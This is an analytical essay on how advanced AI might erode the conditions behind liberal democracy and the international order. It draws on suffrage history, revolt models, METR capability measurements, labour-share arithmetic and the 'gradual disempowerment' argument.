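# Assumptions of liberal democracy and the international order that advanced AI may undermine

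## What do democracy and the international order take for granted?

Liberal democracy is a form of government in which the public chooses its rulers in free elections, every adult has a vote, and individual rights, courts and divided powers limit what the winners can do. The international order is the rules and practices that states have followed, with many breaches, since 1945. People usually defend both on moral grounds, but both also depend on facts about the world. Rulers need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Watching everyone costs too much. Persuading a large public takes a lot of human effort. No great power can destroy another's nuclear arsenal in a single strike. Advanced AI, meaning AI systems that can do much of the work people do, including long tasks without supervision, could make some of these facts false.

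The worry is recent. In 2018, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *The Atlantic* that AI might remove the disadvantage dictatorships face when they process information centrally. In 2021, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, asked in the essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* whether democracy would survive once ordinary people were no longer economically useful. Longer works followed in 2025, including *Gradual Disempowerment* by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, *The Intelligence Curse* by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, and *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson and co-authors.

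### The working parts

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which maintains the largest dataset on democracy, divides liberal democracy into an electoral and a liberal component. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines the electoral component as requiring free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, elected officials who actually wield power, parties that can form and compete, and enough freedom of speech, media and civil society for a reasonably level contest. The liberal component adds a legislature and courts that check the executive, and a rule of law that protects equal civil liberties. A country can have the electoral component without the liberal one. Between 2009 and 2025, the number of liberal democracies fell from 45 to 31, while the number of countries with only the electoral component rose from 46 to 56.

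Nearly all democratic processes depend on language. In their 2024 review *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues point out that voters use language to learn about candidates, lawmakers to legislate, and interest groups to lobby. That is one reason machines that produce fluent text can affect so many parts of democracy at once.

The international order has no single constitution. The United Nations Charter of 1945 establishes the sovereign equality of states and bans conquest. States conduct their routine business through treaties and open trade. All of this rests on nuclear deterrence between the great powers, which no treaty created. Deterrence depends on second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. As long as each side has this ability, neither gains by firing first.

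### Premises, conditions and design choices

"Assumption" can mean several things here, and the right to comment on a draft regulation shows the differences. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies, with some exceptions, to publish a proposed rule, accept written comments from anyone, and consider them before issuing the final rule. Courts also require an agency to respond to the significant points and can strike down a rule if it does not.

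Democratic procedure rests on the moral premise that the people who will live under a rule are political equals and are entitled to be heard, whether or not they are rich, expert or useful. Nothing a machine does can refute this premise, because it is a claim about what people are owed.

The procedure also needs an enabling condition, a fact about the world without which it would not work. The agency must have some reason to care what people write. It currently has several reasons. Commenters know things that officials do not, such as what a rule would cost a small dairy. The agency needs most of them to comply without resisting. The politicians above the agency also need votes and tax revenue from the same people. Without these reasons, the agency could still carry out every step of the consultation and ignore the comments.

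The public comment procedure sets no general limit on how many comments a person may send and requires no proof that a person wrote them. This was sensible when a comment took an evening to write, because the effort kept the number of comments small and meant that most people who wrote in cared about the matter. A language model can now draft a thousand different comments in less than an evening.

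The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An agency overwhelmed by machine-written comments can verify identities, cap submissions, or invite a random sample of citizens to comment. These repairs cost money and make the process somewhat less open, but they are ordinary administrative reforms. Such reforms cannot restore a lost enabling condition, because the problem lies outside the procedure. Among states, sovereign equality is a premise and second-strike capability is an enabling condition. The Cold War practice of limiting missile launchers was a design choice that suited the technology of the day, since satellites could count launchers.

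Much of the disagreement about AI and democracy is over whether democracy's design choices or the conditions behind them are at stake. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a 34-chapter handbook that treats democracy as a permanent work in progress and explores how to upgrade it with AI, for instance through new voting methods or tools that help citizens deliberate. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, similarly mapped projects that use AI to improve representation, participation and public services. Such upgrades are a good answer where old design choices have stopped working, but a weaker one to the danger described in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (Jackson and Woolley, 2025), which predicts that AI may speed up the concentration of wealth and power and leave only the façade of democracy. Democratic procedures would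 then survive without the conditions behind them.

Summerfield and colleagues sort the same issues into epistemic impacts, on citizens' ability to make informed choices; material impacts, on the machinery of elections and administration; and foundational impacts, on the principles and balance of power on which democracy rests. They pair each danger with an opportunity. Their categories are less useful than the distinction between conditions and design choices for judging whether a given harm can be repaired. That distinction is not perfectly clean, though. The belief that people are equals may have spread because rulers needed those people. If so, the premise depends more on the facts than it seems to.

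### What to ask, and how far to trust the answer

Each assumption raises three questions. The first is whether the institution depends on it, since a condition may have helped bring democracy about without being needed to keep it going. The second is whether AI has changed the assumed fact or could change it, which means looking at what people do with AI as well as at how models perform in tests. The third is what could do the same job as the lost condition without relying on the same fact. For example, a law that guarantees every citizen an income does not by itself replace leverage (what citizens can make a ruler lose by refusing to cooperate), because a ruler whom nobody can hurt can repeal the law.

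The evidence comes in four grades. A claim is *observed* if what it describes has happened. For example, AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps, carried out several high-profile hacks in 2026, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) notes. A claim is *shown in experiment* if researchers have produced the effect under controlled conditions. In one trial that Summerfield and colleagues review, messages written by GPT-3, a 2020 language model, raised American voters' support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by about 2 to 4%.

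A claim is *inferred from history or models* if it extends past cases or a fitted trend to a new situation. It is *conjectured* if someone has given reasons for it but no case, test or model yet supports it. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the remark and calls the idea of an overthrow that soon an outlier. The claim is a conjecture regardless of who makes it.

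These grades describe the kind of support a claim has, not how likely it is to be true, so a conjecture may still be right. An observed effect may also be too small to matter. An argument with several steps gets the grade of its weakest step. For example, experiments show that AI can write persuasive messages, but it is conjecture that whoever owns the best AI will therefore win elections.

The assumptions in question, in their simplest form, are these:

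- Rulers had to give ordinary people the vote because they needed them as soldiers and workers.
- If most people stopped working, the economy would stop too.
- Governments live on taxes from their own people.
- Nobody can seize power, or hold it, without many willing helpers.
- Watching everyone and planning everything from the centre is beyond any state's means.
- Voters can judge for themselves, from facts they share with other voters.
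- Institutions can tell who is speaking and count each person once.
- Laws, elections and courts can keep up with what they govern.
- No great power can disarm another with a first strike.
- States need each other's goods, markets and people.
- States can check whether other states keep their promises.

### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It times human experts on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this "50% time horizon" measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about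 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test has few very long tasks and the newest models pass most of its tasks. Since May, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Newer evidence, from November 2026, shows fast but uneven progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of agents inside the company, on research tasks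 that take a person two to four hours, rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents can complete only shorter tasks when more reliability is required. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with four hours for the best model on METR's 80% chart.

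How fast this will change is in dispute. METR reported on November 5 that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and credited AI assistance with most of the acceleration. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that suggests higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. Simple extrapolation is also problematic. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

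For politics, the kind of task AI can do matters more than the task's exact length. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success. This is true of governing, policing and bargaining. Nobody has yet demonstrated artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all economically useful mental work, so arguments that depend on it are at best inferences.

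### A decline that began before capable AI

Democracy was declining well before any of these AI systems existed. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, though borderline cases mean there could be anywhere from 74 to 95 democracies. Of the world's people, 74% live in autocracies and 7% in liberal democracies. In 2025 the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. The level of democracy is falling in 44 countries, up from 12 in 2005.

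The timing depends on what one averages. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1. The average country peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and has since lost 10%. Weighted by population, the index peaked at 0.39 in 2003 and has lost 30%, which takes the average person back to the level of 1978. Weighted by the size of economies, it peaked at 0.60 in 2000 and has lost more than 36%. (The Carnegie Endowment's paper gives 1985 as the equivalent year for the average person in 2024. V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset annually, so some of the distance between 1985 and 1978 may be revision.)

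All three averages began falling at least ten years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so ChatGPT cannot have started the decline. The governments now eroding democracy are also using methods that long predate AI. Of these 44 governments, 32 censor the media and 30 repress civil society. In the United States, Nord and colleagues attribute the decline to a rapid concentration of power in the presidency, with the score for legislative checks falling by a third in a single year.

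AI may still have played a smaller role. Recommendation algorithms on social media are older than chatbots, and many people blame them for polarization, although Summerfield and colleagues note that researchers have come to question whether filter bubbles make people more partisan. AI may also have steepened the decline since 2022. The worldwide drop can't show this by itself, because democracy was already declining. Showing it would require evidence that democracy fell faster where governments or parties used AI than in similar places where they did not.

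Governments in 2025 still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and many of them dismantled democracy anyway. Depending on the people they rule is clearly not enough to keep governments democratic. It might still be necessary for democracy, and we can look for evidence of that in the period when most people first got the vote.

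## Did people win the vote because rulers needed them?

The gravest warnings about AI and democracy rest on the assumption that elites gave people the vote because they needed them, and would have no reason to keep sharing power once that need ended. History partly supports the first claim, since countries fighting a war with conscripts were several times as likely as others to give more men the vote. But the need for soldiers does not explain why women got the vote, and some democracies have lasted for decades after giving up their mass armies.

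### Why would a ruler share power?

Extending the vote is risky for rulers, because new voters can tax them or vote them out. One explanation for why elites did it anyway is that they feared revolt. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's electoral reform of 1832, reportedly said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution" (quoted in *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel's 2026 review of research on automation and democracy).

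Another explanation is that rulers needed soldiers. People are more willing to accept a draft from a government they helped choose, so rulers traded political rights for military service. A draft is a kind of tax that takes people's labour and sometimes their lives, and a similar argument applies to taxes on money. Wars are expensive, and citizens who fund them can demand a say in government in return.

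The last main explanation is that employers came to need educated workers. Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, divides industrial history by the kind of worker that factories relied on. Early British mill owners replaced skilled artisans with unskilled labourers. Labour's share of British national income fell from about 60% in 1800 to 45% in 1845, and British men were shorter on average in 1850 than in 1760. The mills could not run without these workers, but an owner could easily replace any one of them, and full democracy remained impossible. Twentieth-century factories needed people who could read a machine's instructions, install it and repair it. Average pay in the American car industry rose from $594 a year in 1904 to more than $1,600 in 1924. Boix argues that as the working class grew richer and incomes became more equal, the wealthy could accept universal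 suffrage.

The dates only partly fit this account. France and Switzerland gave all men the vote in 1848, long before the assembly line. Demand for skilled workers is therefore a better explanation of why mass democracy lasted than of how it began. The British mills show that workers can be essential as a group and still have little power if each is easy to replace and they cannot act together.

### When revolt pays

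The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed the best-known formal theory of democracy as a response to revolt. Acemoglu's MIT lecture slides, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026), present a simple version. A rich minority rules a poor majority and receives a share θ of all income, leaving 1−θ for the poor. If the poor revolt, they always win, but the revolt permanently destroys a share μ of the economy. They divide the remaining 1−μ among themselves, so they are better off revolting when θ is greater than μ. For example, if the rich receive half of all income and a revolt would destroy 40% of the economy, the poor would have 60% of the original total after a revolt instead of 50%.

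The rich might give up power, instead of just handing out money, because the poor can organise a revolt only now and then. The rich can promise to share their income when a revolt threatens, but both sides know the rich may stop once the danger has passed. The rarer these threats are, the less credible the promise is. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because it turns their temporary power to revolt into lasting legal power. The rich lose more by this than by any other concession, so in the model they choose it only when the poor would not believe a lesser promise and when they would lose too much by using repression.

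Acemoglu and Robinson's theory assumes that revolts always succeed, so it leaves out the factor that AI might change most, the probability of success. As an illustration that is not part of their theory, suppose a revolt succeeds with probability p and the poor get nothing if it fails. On average, the poor then gain from revolting when p(1−μ) is greater than 1−θ. The table keeps μ at 0.4 and varies p and θ.

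| Situation | Rich share of income (θ) | Chance that revolt succeeds (p) | Expected gain from revolt, p(1−μ) | Income without revolt, 1−θ | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work and the fighting | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.50 | Yes, barely |
| Machines do the work | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.10 | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Machines do the work and the fighting | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | No |

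Automating work alone strengthens the threat of revolt because the poor have less to lose, but automating force removes the threat even though the poor are just as poor. It also lowers the share of all income that a ruler must leave the poor to keep the peace, from at least 54% when a revolt has a 90% chance of success to 6% when the chance is 10%. Modest improvements in policing would not remove the threat. When the poor receive 10% of income (θ = 0.9), they gain by revolting whenever the chance of success is above one in six.

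These numbers are illustrative and show only the direction of each effect. People can also die in a failed revolt, which is worse than the payoff of zero assumed here, and automation might change how much of the economy a revolt would destroy. More seriously, the poor in this model can revolt but not strike, so the model omits the bargaining power that workers lose when machines replace them.

A stronger threat of revolt does not necessarily bring democracy, either. Greater inequality makes the poor more willing to revolt, but it also makes the rich more willing to pay for repression, because a poor majority would vote for higher taxes in a democracy. Acemoglu concludes that democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality. Where inequality is low, the poor do not threaten to revolt, and where it is very high, the rich would rather repress than concede. Automating work could therefore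 lead to a more violent dictatorship instead of a new bargain.

Unrest often comes before reform, but it is much harder to show that rulers granted the vote to make a promise credible, as this theory claims. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened European governments felt between 1820 and 1938. They found robust evidence that this threat led to wider suffrage, and some evidence that war did too. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, summarises studies that looked for the specific steps of the theory. David Art examined 16 Western democratisations and found significant evidence that fear of revolution drove reform in only two, with ambiguous evidence in three more. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman found that about half of 78 transitions between 1980 and 2008 took place amid conflict over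 who gets what.

### Conscripts, war and the male vote

If rulers traded votes for soldiers, countries with a draft should have extended the vote more often. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested this with records from 1817 to around 2000. Its main analysis dropped each country once all its men could vote, which left 1,371 country-years (each is one country observed for one year). Governments in this sample extended the vote to new classes of men 47 times, first in Portugal in 1834 and last in Brazil in 1985. The paper estimated the yearly chance of an extension, taking into account income per head, economic growth, urbanisation, rural inequality and dependence on oil and minerals.

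Countries without a draft had about a 1.5% chance of extending the male vote in a given year, in both peace and war. With a draft, the chance was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. Only the 11.9% figure differs significantly from the others. If each year's chance is independent, a country with a draft has about a 40% chance of extending the vote during a four-year war, compared with 6% for a country without one.

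Canada, Britain and Germany are examples of this trade between the vote and military service. In 1917, Canada needed conscripts for the First World War, but conscription was unpopular. Parliament gave the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including nurses and soldiers under 21. Britain introduced a draft during the war and abolished the property requirement for male voters in 1918. Germany had universal male suffrage from 1871, just after its war with France, and required all men to serve in the military.

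Fear of armed men could produce a similar pattern, so Ingesson and colleagues tried to distinguish fear from a bargain. A revolt by soldiers is most dangerous just after a war, when they no longer have a foreign enemy to hold off. Fear of a revolt should also lead to broader reforms, such as making the government answer to an elected parliament. But they found no link between conscription and transitions to democracy in 6,317 country-years of authoritarian rule, even just after wars. They conclude that rulers were compensating the men they sent to fight.

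This is good evidence for a link between fighting with conscripts and the male vote, though it is still an inference from history that one caused the other. Forty-seven extensions is a small sample, and governments that fight large wars with conscripts also need more factory workers and more taxes, so the apparent effect of the draft may partly reflect those needs. Adam Przeworski, a political scientist whose suffrage data the study used, had earlier found weak or no evidence that governments extended the vote to motivate soldiers. But he did not estimate the effect of conscription, and in the newer study war makes a difference only in countries with a draft.

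### Democracies outlived the mass army

The mass army was a product of technology. Before railways, soldiers mostly had to live off the land they marched through, so an army of a million would soon have starved. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The average army of a great power at war had about 180,000 men in the eighteenth century, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth.

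The researchers looked for sudden changes in army size around important technological or political dates. After 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, wartime armies were larger by about 2 million men on average, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when effective cruise missiles were becoming available, that share fell by 2 percentage points. The French Revolution of 1789, with its idea of a whole nation in arms, brought no comparable jump. A version published in 2014 reaches the same conclusions. The railway result is more reliable than the missile result, because the great powers fought few wars after 1970 and acquired many other long-range weapons in the same decades.

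Onorato and colleagues also found that democracies had about 1.3 percentage points more of their population in the military than other great powers did, which fits the idea that political rights made people more willing to serve. Technology created a need for millions of soldiers and later reduced it, which is the closest historical parallel to what AI might do to the need for workers.

If democracy had depended on the mass army, it should have weakened when the army shrank. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both remained democracies. Worldwide, democracy spread furthest in the decades when great powers needed fewer soldiers. According to Boix, between 30 and 40% of sovereign states were democracies in the mid-twentieth century and about 60% in the early 2000s.

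Someone who believes in the bargain could reply that governments still needed people as workers and taxpayers after they stopped needing them as soldiers. The end of the mass army shows that democracy can survive the loss of one source of leverage, but it isn't evidence of what would happen if people lost all of them. A weaker reply is that the effect may be late, because institutions outlast the conditions that created them. American democracy's recent decline, for example, came some 50 years after the draft ended. But nobody has shown a connection between the two events, and a theory that allows a delay of any length can explain a decline at any date.

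### Women, movements and mistakes

A bargain over military service doesn't explain why women won the vote. No country in Ingesson and colleagues' data conscripted women on a large scale, and when they repeated their analysis for women, they found no link between conscription and reforms that gave only women the vote. This strengthens their case that conscription mattered for men, but it means women's suffrage needs another explanation. Boix reports that in 1914 about a fifth of independent states had competitive elections and votes for all men, while women could vote on the same terms as men in only four. German women got the vote when the empire collapsed in 1918, 47 years after German men. Britain's Parliament gave the vote to many women over 30 the same year, which Ingesson and colleagues attribute mainly to women's part in the war effort. Women's suffrage is therefore strong evidence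 against an explanation based only on soldiers, but weaker evidence against the wider idea that rulers reward people they need.

Other writers credit organised movements. Jacobin's *Like Voting Rights?* (2018), an essay in a socialist magazine, argues that Europe's ruling classes withheld the vote for as long as they could and gave way only when workers mobilised or a continental war killed working-class men in huge numbers. This account is partisan, but it agrees with Acemoglu that people partly took the vote and did not simply receive it. Both accounts also have the same weakness as reassurance about AI. A movement needs some way to pressure a government, and strikes and mass protests work less well if the government can do without the strikers and easily disperse the protesters.

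Acemoglu is sceptical that democracy spread because elites became more enlightened. He points out that it usually arrived during intense conflict, and that growing enlightenment does not explain why it arrived when and where it did. Ideas could still have influenced what the conflict was about. Someone who believes that all people are political equals will ask for more than votes for soldiers, and a movement that wins the vote on that principle still has a claim to it if the army shrinks.

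Treisman questions the assumption, shared by most of these theories, that rulers chose democracy on purpose. He examined 316 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015, summarised each from historical sources, and rated how well different explanations fit. Depending on the definition of democracy, at least one theory of deliberate choice probably fit 22 to 39% of the cases, and mistakes by rulers probably contributed to 67 to 85%. Some cases involved both. For example, France's King Louis-Philippe underestimated the opposition in 1848 and lost his throne. Augusto Pinochet called a referendum in Chile and Argentina's Leopoldo Galtieri started a war, each expecting to win. Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions that were meant to strengthen the Soviet system.

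These ratings are one scholar's judgments, and Treisman makes no general causal claim. He studied only cases in which democracy emerged, so he cannot say how often rulers make the same mistakes and stay in power. His findings still weaken the idea that democracy came from a simple bargain, but they do not show that leverage was unimportant. A mistake brings down a ruler only if somebody can take advantage of it. Louis-Philippe lost his throne after misjudging the Paris crowds because they were strong enough to overthrow him. If machines had guarded his palace, he might have made the same mistake and stayed in power.

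### What keeps a democracy going

Democracy declined between the world wars, as it has recently, even though governments still needed people. By Boix's count, 28 countries had competitive elections and votes for all men just after the First World War. By 1940 only 13 did, although governments everywhere still depended on workers and many depended on conscripts. Italy drafted men from 1861 to 1943, a period in which it first widened the vote and later became a dictatorship under Benito Mussolini.

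Ingesson and colleagues found that conscription made neither coups nor other democratic breakdowns less likely. General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff in the Second World War, had believed that an army of citizens would protect a democracy from plotters in the military. But Argentina had conscription for most of the twentieth century, and its military overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Conscripts also helped carry out the Chilean coup of 1973. The researchers suggest that officers' attitudes matter more than how the army recruits its soldiers, since conscripts who oppose a coup cannot easily coordinate a refusal.

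The simple revolt model can't show whether democracy will last, because it assumes that democracy is permanent once the rich concede it. Acemoglu and Robinson drop this assumption in a later model, in which the elite and the citizens repeatedly compete for control. The citizens' power comes from their numbers, plus a fixed bonus if the country is a democracy. The elite's power comes from what its members spend, for example on lobbying. In the basic version, the elite responds to democracy by spending just enough extra to cancel the citizens' bonus, so it is as likely to get the economic system it wants as it would be under a dictatorship. Democracy changes the outcome only if it also limits how much power the elite can acquire.

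In the model, the elite also win more often when each unit of their spending buys more political power. AI that makes lobbying, propaganda or policing cheaper would increase what that spending buys, but AI might also help citizens organise, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. The application to AI is still a conjecture, but it suggests that limits on what wealth can buy in politics may do more to preserve democracy than the conditions under which people first won the vote.

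Przeworski offers a more hopeful explanation of why democracies survive. In the 1990s he and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per head than Argentina had in 1975. He argues that people in rich countries have too much to lose from fighting over an election, because the losers live comfortably and can try again next time. If he is right, economic growth from AI should make democracies safer, provided the losers still live comfortably. A high average income does not guarantee that when most of the income goes to a few owners. Vanessa Boese and co-authors, whom von Knebel cites, also found that economic development makes democratic decline less likely to start but does not help stop it afterwards. Only about a fifth of the democracies that began to decline avoided a breakdown.

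### From the history to AI

Von Knebel's recent review considers what this implies for AI. It attributes the rise of democracy to growing equality, military needs and the demand for educated workers, and its survival to stronger economies, success in war and better use of information. Von Knebel finds reasons for concern about how large-scale automation would affect each of these factors. He considers the automation of labour and rising inequality the greatest dangers. In one scenario, elites face growing demands for redistribution just as they stop needing workers. In the other, automated weapons replace citizen armies and make revolts easier to suppress.

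Von Knebel's review treats the rise and the survival of democracy as separate questions, which is a strength because many warnings about AI jump from one to the other. But it has no quantitative test, so it does not estimate how much each factor contributed to democracy or how much automation it would take to undermine it. He also emphasises factors that automation would probably affect and largely sets aside others, such as having democratic neighbours or past experience of political pluralism. The review can therefore identify how AI might harm democracy, but not how much of democracy's support would remain.

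The review's treatment of revolt is also weak. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt drove democratisation, mainly because countries with many guns are no more democratic than others. He notes that Libya had 15.5 guns per 100 people under Muammar al-Qaddafi, and the rebels still needed NATO's air force. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the ability to revolt, which also depends on how many people take part, how well they organise and whether soldiers are willing to shoot them. Studies that measure unrest more directly, such as Aidt and Jensen's, find a larger role for fear of revolt. Playing down revolt is also hard to reconcile with the review's own military path, in which easier repression helps dictators.

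Von Knebel suggests that the most stable future autocracies might resemble today's Gulf states, whose rulers use oil money to provide services to their citizens. In the illustration above, too, a ruler who is almost certain to defeat a revolt can keep the peace with a small share of national income. That such a state could arise from an established democracy is a conjecture, because history offers no close precedent among the great powers that gave up their mass armies. Their governments still depended on their people to run factories, staff offices and pay taxes, so none of them is an example of a democracy whose government needed almost none of its people.

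## What leverage remains if AI does most of the work?

In theory, strikes give citizens some leverage as long as people do any essential job, but almost none once machines can do every such job. Citizens would still have their votes, savings and spending, but these give them leverage only while those in power have a reason to respect them. As of late 2026, the economy still needs most people's work, and nobody has shown that AI has reduced citizens' political leverage.

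### What a strike costs

The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work. Economists often describe an economy's output as K^α L^(1−α), where K is capital (machines, buildings and software), L is labour, and α is between 0 and 1. If employers pay each worker what an extra worker would add to output, the labour share equals 1−α. The exponent 1−α also determines how much output falls when people stop working.

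Suppose half of all workers go on strike while the machines keep running. Output falls to 0.5^(1−α) of its previous level, where 1−α is the labour share. If that share is 0.6, output falls by about 34%, which is worse than the Great Depression in the United States. If it is 0.05, output falls by about 3.4%, which is comparable to a recession. A government would have to negotiate in the first case but could probably wait out the strike in the second.

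The formula multiplies capital and labour, so output is zero if nobody works, however small the labour share is. That makes sense only if machines can't do some necessary jobs. If they can do every job, human and machine output add up, and a strike reduces output by no more than the strikers were producing. The table shows how much output falls in each case.

| Who stops work | People still essential, labour share 60% | People still essential, labour share 5% | Machines can do every job, labour share 5% |
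|---|---|---|---|
| Half of workers | 34% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Nine in ten | 75% | 11% | 4.5% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 5% |

A low labour share weakens a partial strike, but a total strike remains devastating until machines can take over the last essential jobs.

The formula also treats all workers as interchangeable. The people who run a power grid or guide aircraft earn a tiny part of national income but could stop much of the economy within hours. As machines take over other work, leverage may become concentrated in a few such jobs, and the people in them will not necessarily use it on everyone else's behalf. A strike can also do the most damage before employers have rearranged the work, and AI that can quickly learn a striker's job shortens that period. Finally, the formula measures losses to the whole economy, while a ruler may care only about the part that pays for the army.

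### Would elites still accept democracy?

Garfinkel's 2021 essay takes the loss of strikes as one step in a longer argument that democracy may not last:

1. Elites resist democracy because it costs them power and exposes them to policies that ordinary people favour.
2. Industrialisation weakened this resistance. Factories are harder to divide up than land, and educated workers made their employers richer. Crowded cities, mass armies and long supply chains also made unrest more costly.
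3. Machines will eventually do everything people can do, better and more cheaply, so human labour will lose nearly all its value.
4. Strikes and draft resistance will then cost elites nothing. If machines can also suppress protests, elites will have less reason to fear a revolt.
5. Elites will also have more to lose from democracy. Many people will live on welfare and demand a larger share, redistribution will disrupt production less than it does now, and spending on schools will no longer increase growth.

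Garfinkel adds that states have existed for about 5,000 years and that nearly all of them were dictatorships. Democracy has been common for only about two centuries, and many trends of that length have reversed.

The historical argument is weak on its own. For most of those 5,000 years, nearly everyone also farmed, and few people expect a return to farming. The case depends on whether the conditions that made democracy possible will last, so it rests on the economic premises. The second of these is Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, which has a mixed record, and the third is a forecast. The fourth depends on automating force as well as work, because automating work alone gives the poor more reason to revolt.

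The premises explain why elites would refuse to grant the vote, but not why they would revoke it in an established democracy. Revoking it is risky while soldiers, officials and engineers are still human, and courts and parties add further obstacles. The order in which machines take over jobs therefore matters. If soldiers and police are among the last to be replaced, citizens who have lost their economic leverage would still have time to secure other protections. The argument also treats elites as a single group, although rival elites may want elections as protection against each other.

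### Losing influence without anyone taking it

In Garfinkel's account, elites decide to stop sharing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if nobody makes that decision and every AI system does what its owner asks. They focus on the economy, the state and culture. People steer these deliberately, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but also as a by-product of being needed. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more.

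Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of US output, and most consumers get their money by working. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Culture depends on people too, since an ideology that ruins its followers usually dies out along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas to each other could sustain such an ideology without human followers.

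A company that insists on human workers and oversight loses customers to competitors that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states to replace people with AI. Individuals may prefer an AI companion with unlimited patience. Each choice may be sensible for whoever makes it, but together these choices reduce everyone's influence.

When people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to keep influence in others. Companies that profit from automation can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising to protect it. Attempts to fix the problem can also move it elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they rely on a government that no longer needs them. If the state regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they read and believe. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people are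 richer than today but have little say, and an extreme one in which they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

The individual incentives are easy to recognise, but the claim that they add up to a permanent loss of control is a conjecture, which the paper neither models quantitatively nor tests. The paper says that the links between economy, state and culture do not inherently favour human interests, so they can also work in people's favour. For example, voters who lose their jobs can demand regulation before companies become strong enough to block it. The outcome depends on how quickly each effect develops, which nobody has measured.

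History also suggests that being needed protects people less than the argument implies. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers, as British mill owners did on their labourers. This gave the owners a reason to keep them alive and working, but not to treat them well. If employers no longer needed workers, people would lose that minimum protection, which is serious, but much of what citizens of democracies enjoy beyond it came from organising and law.

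### What economists' models say about wages

No economy has been fully automated, so economists have to model it, and their results depend heavily on their assumptions. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats work as a set of tasks of varying complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises as computers improve. The tasks complement each other, so the ones only people can do limit total output. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. New investment raises wages by giving each worker more equipment.

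If human tasks have no maximum complexity, some work always remains for people, and wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages and output both grow by about 2% a year when the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year. Faster automation raises wages further until the share of tasks shrinks by 9% a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow in the long run, but more slowly than output, so labour's share of output falls towards zero. (The paper's summary says labour's share rises to one, which contradicts its own growth rates.) Above 18%, wages fall to what a machine earns for the same work and stay there.

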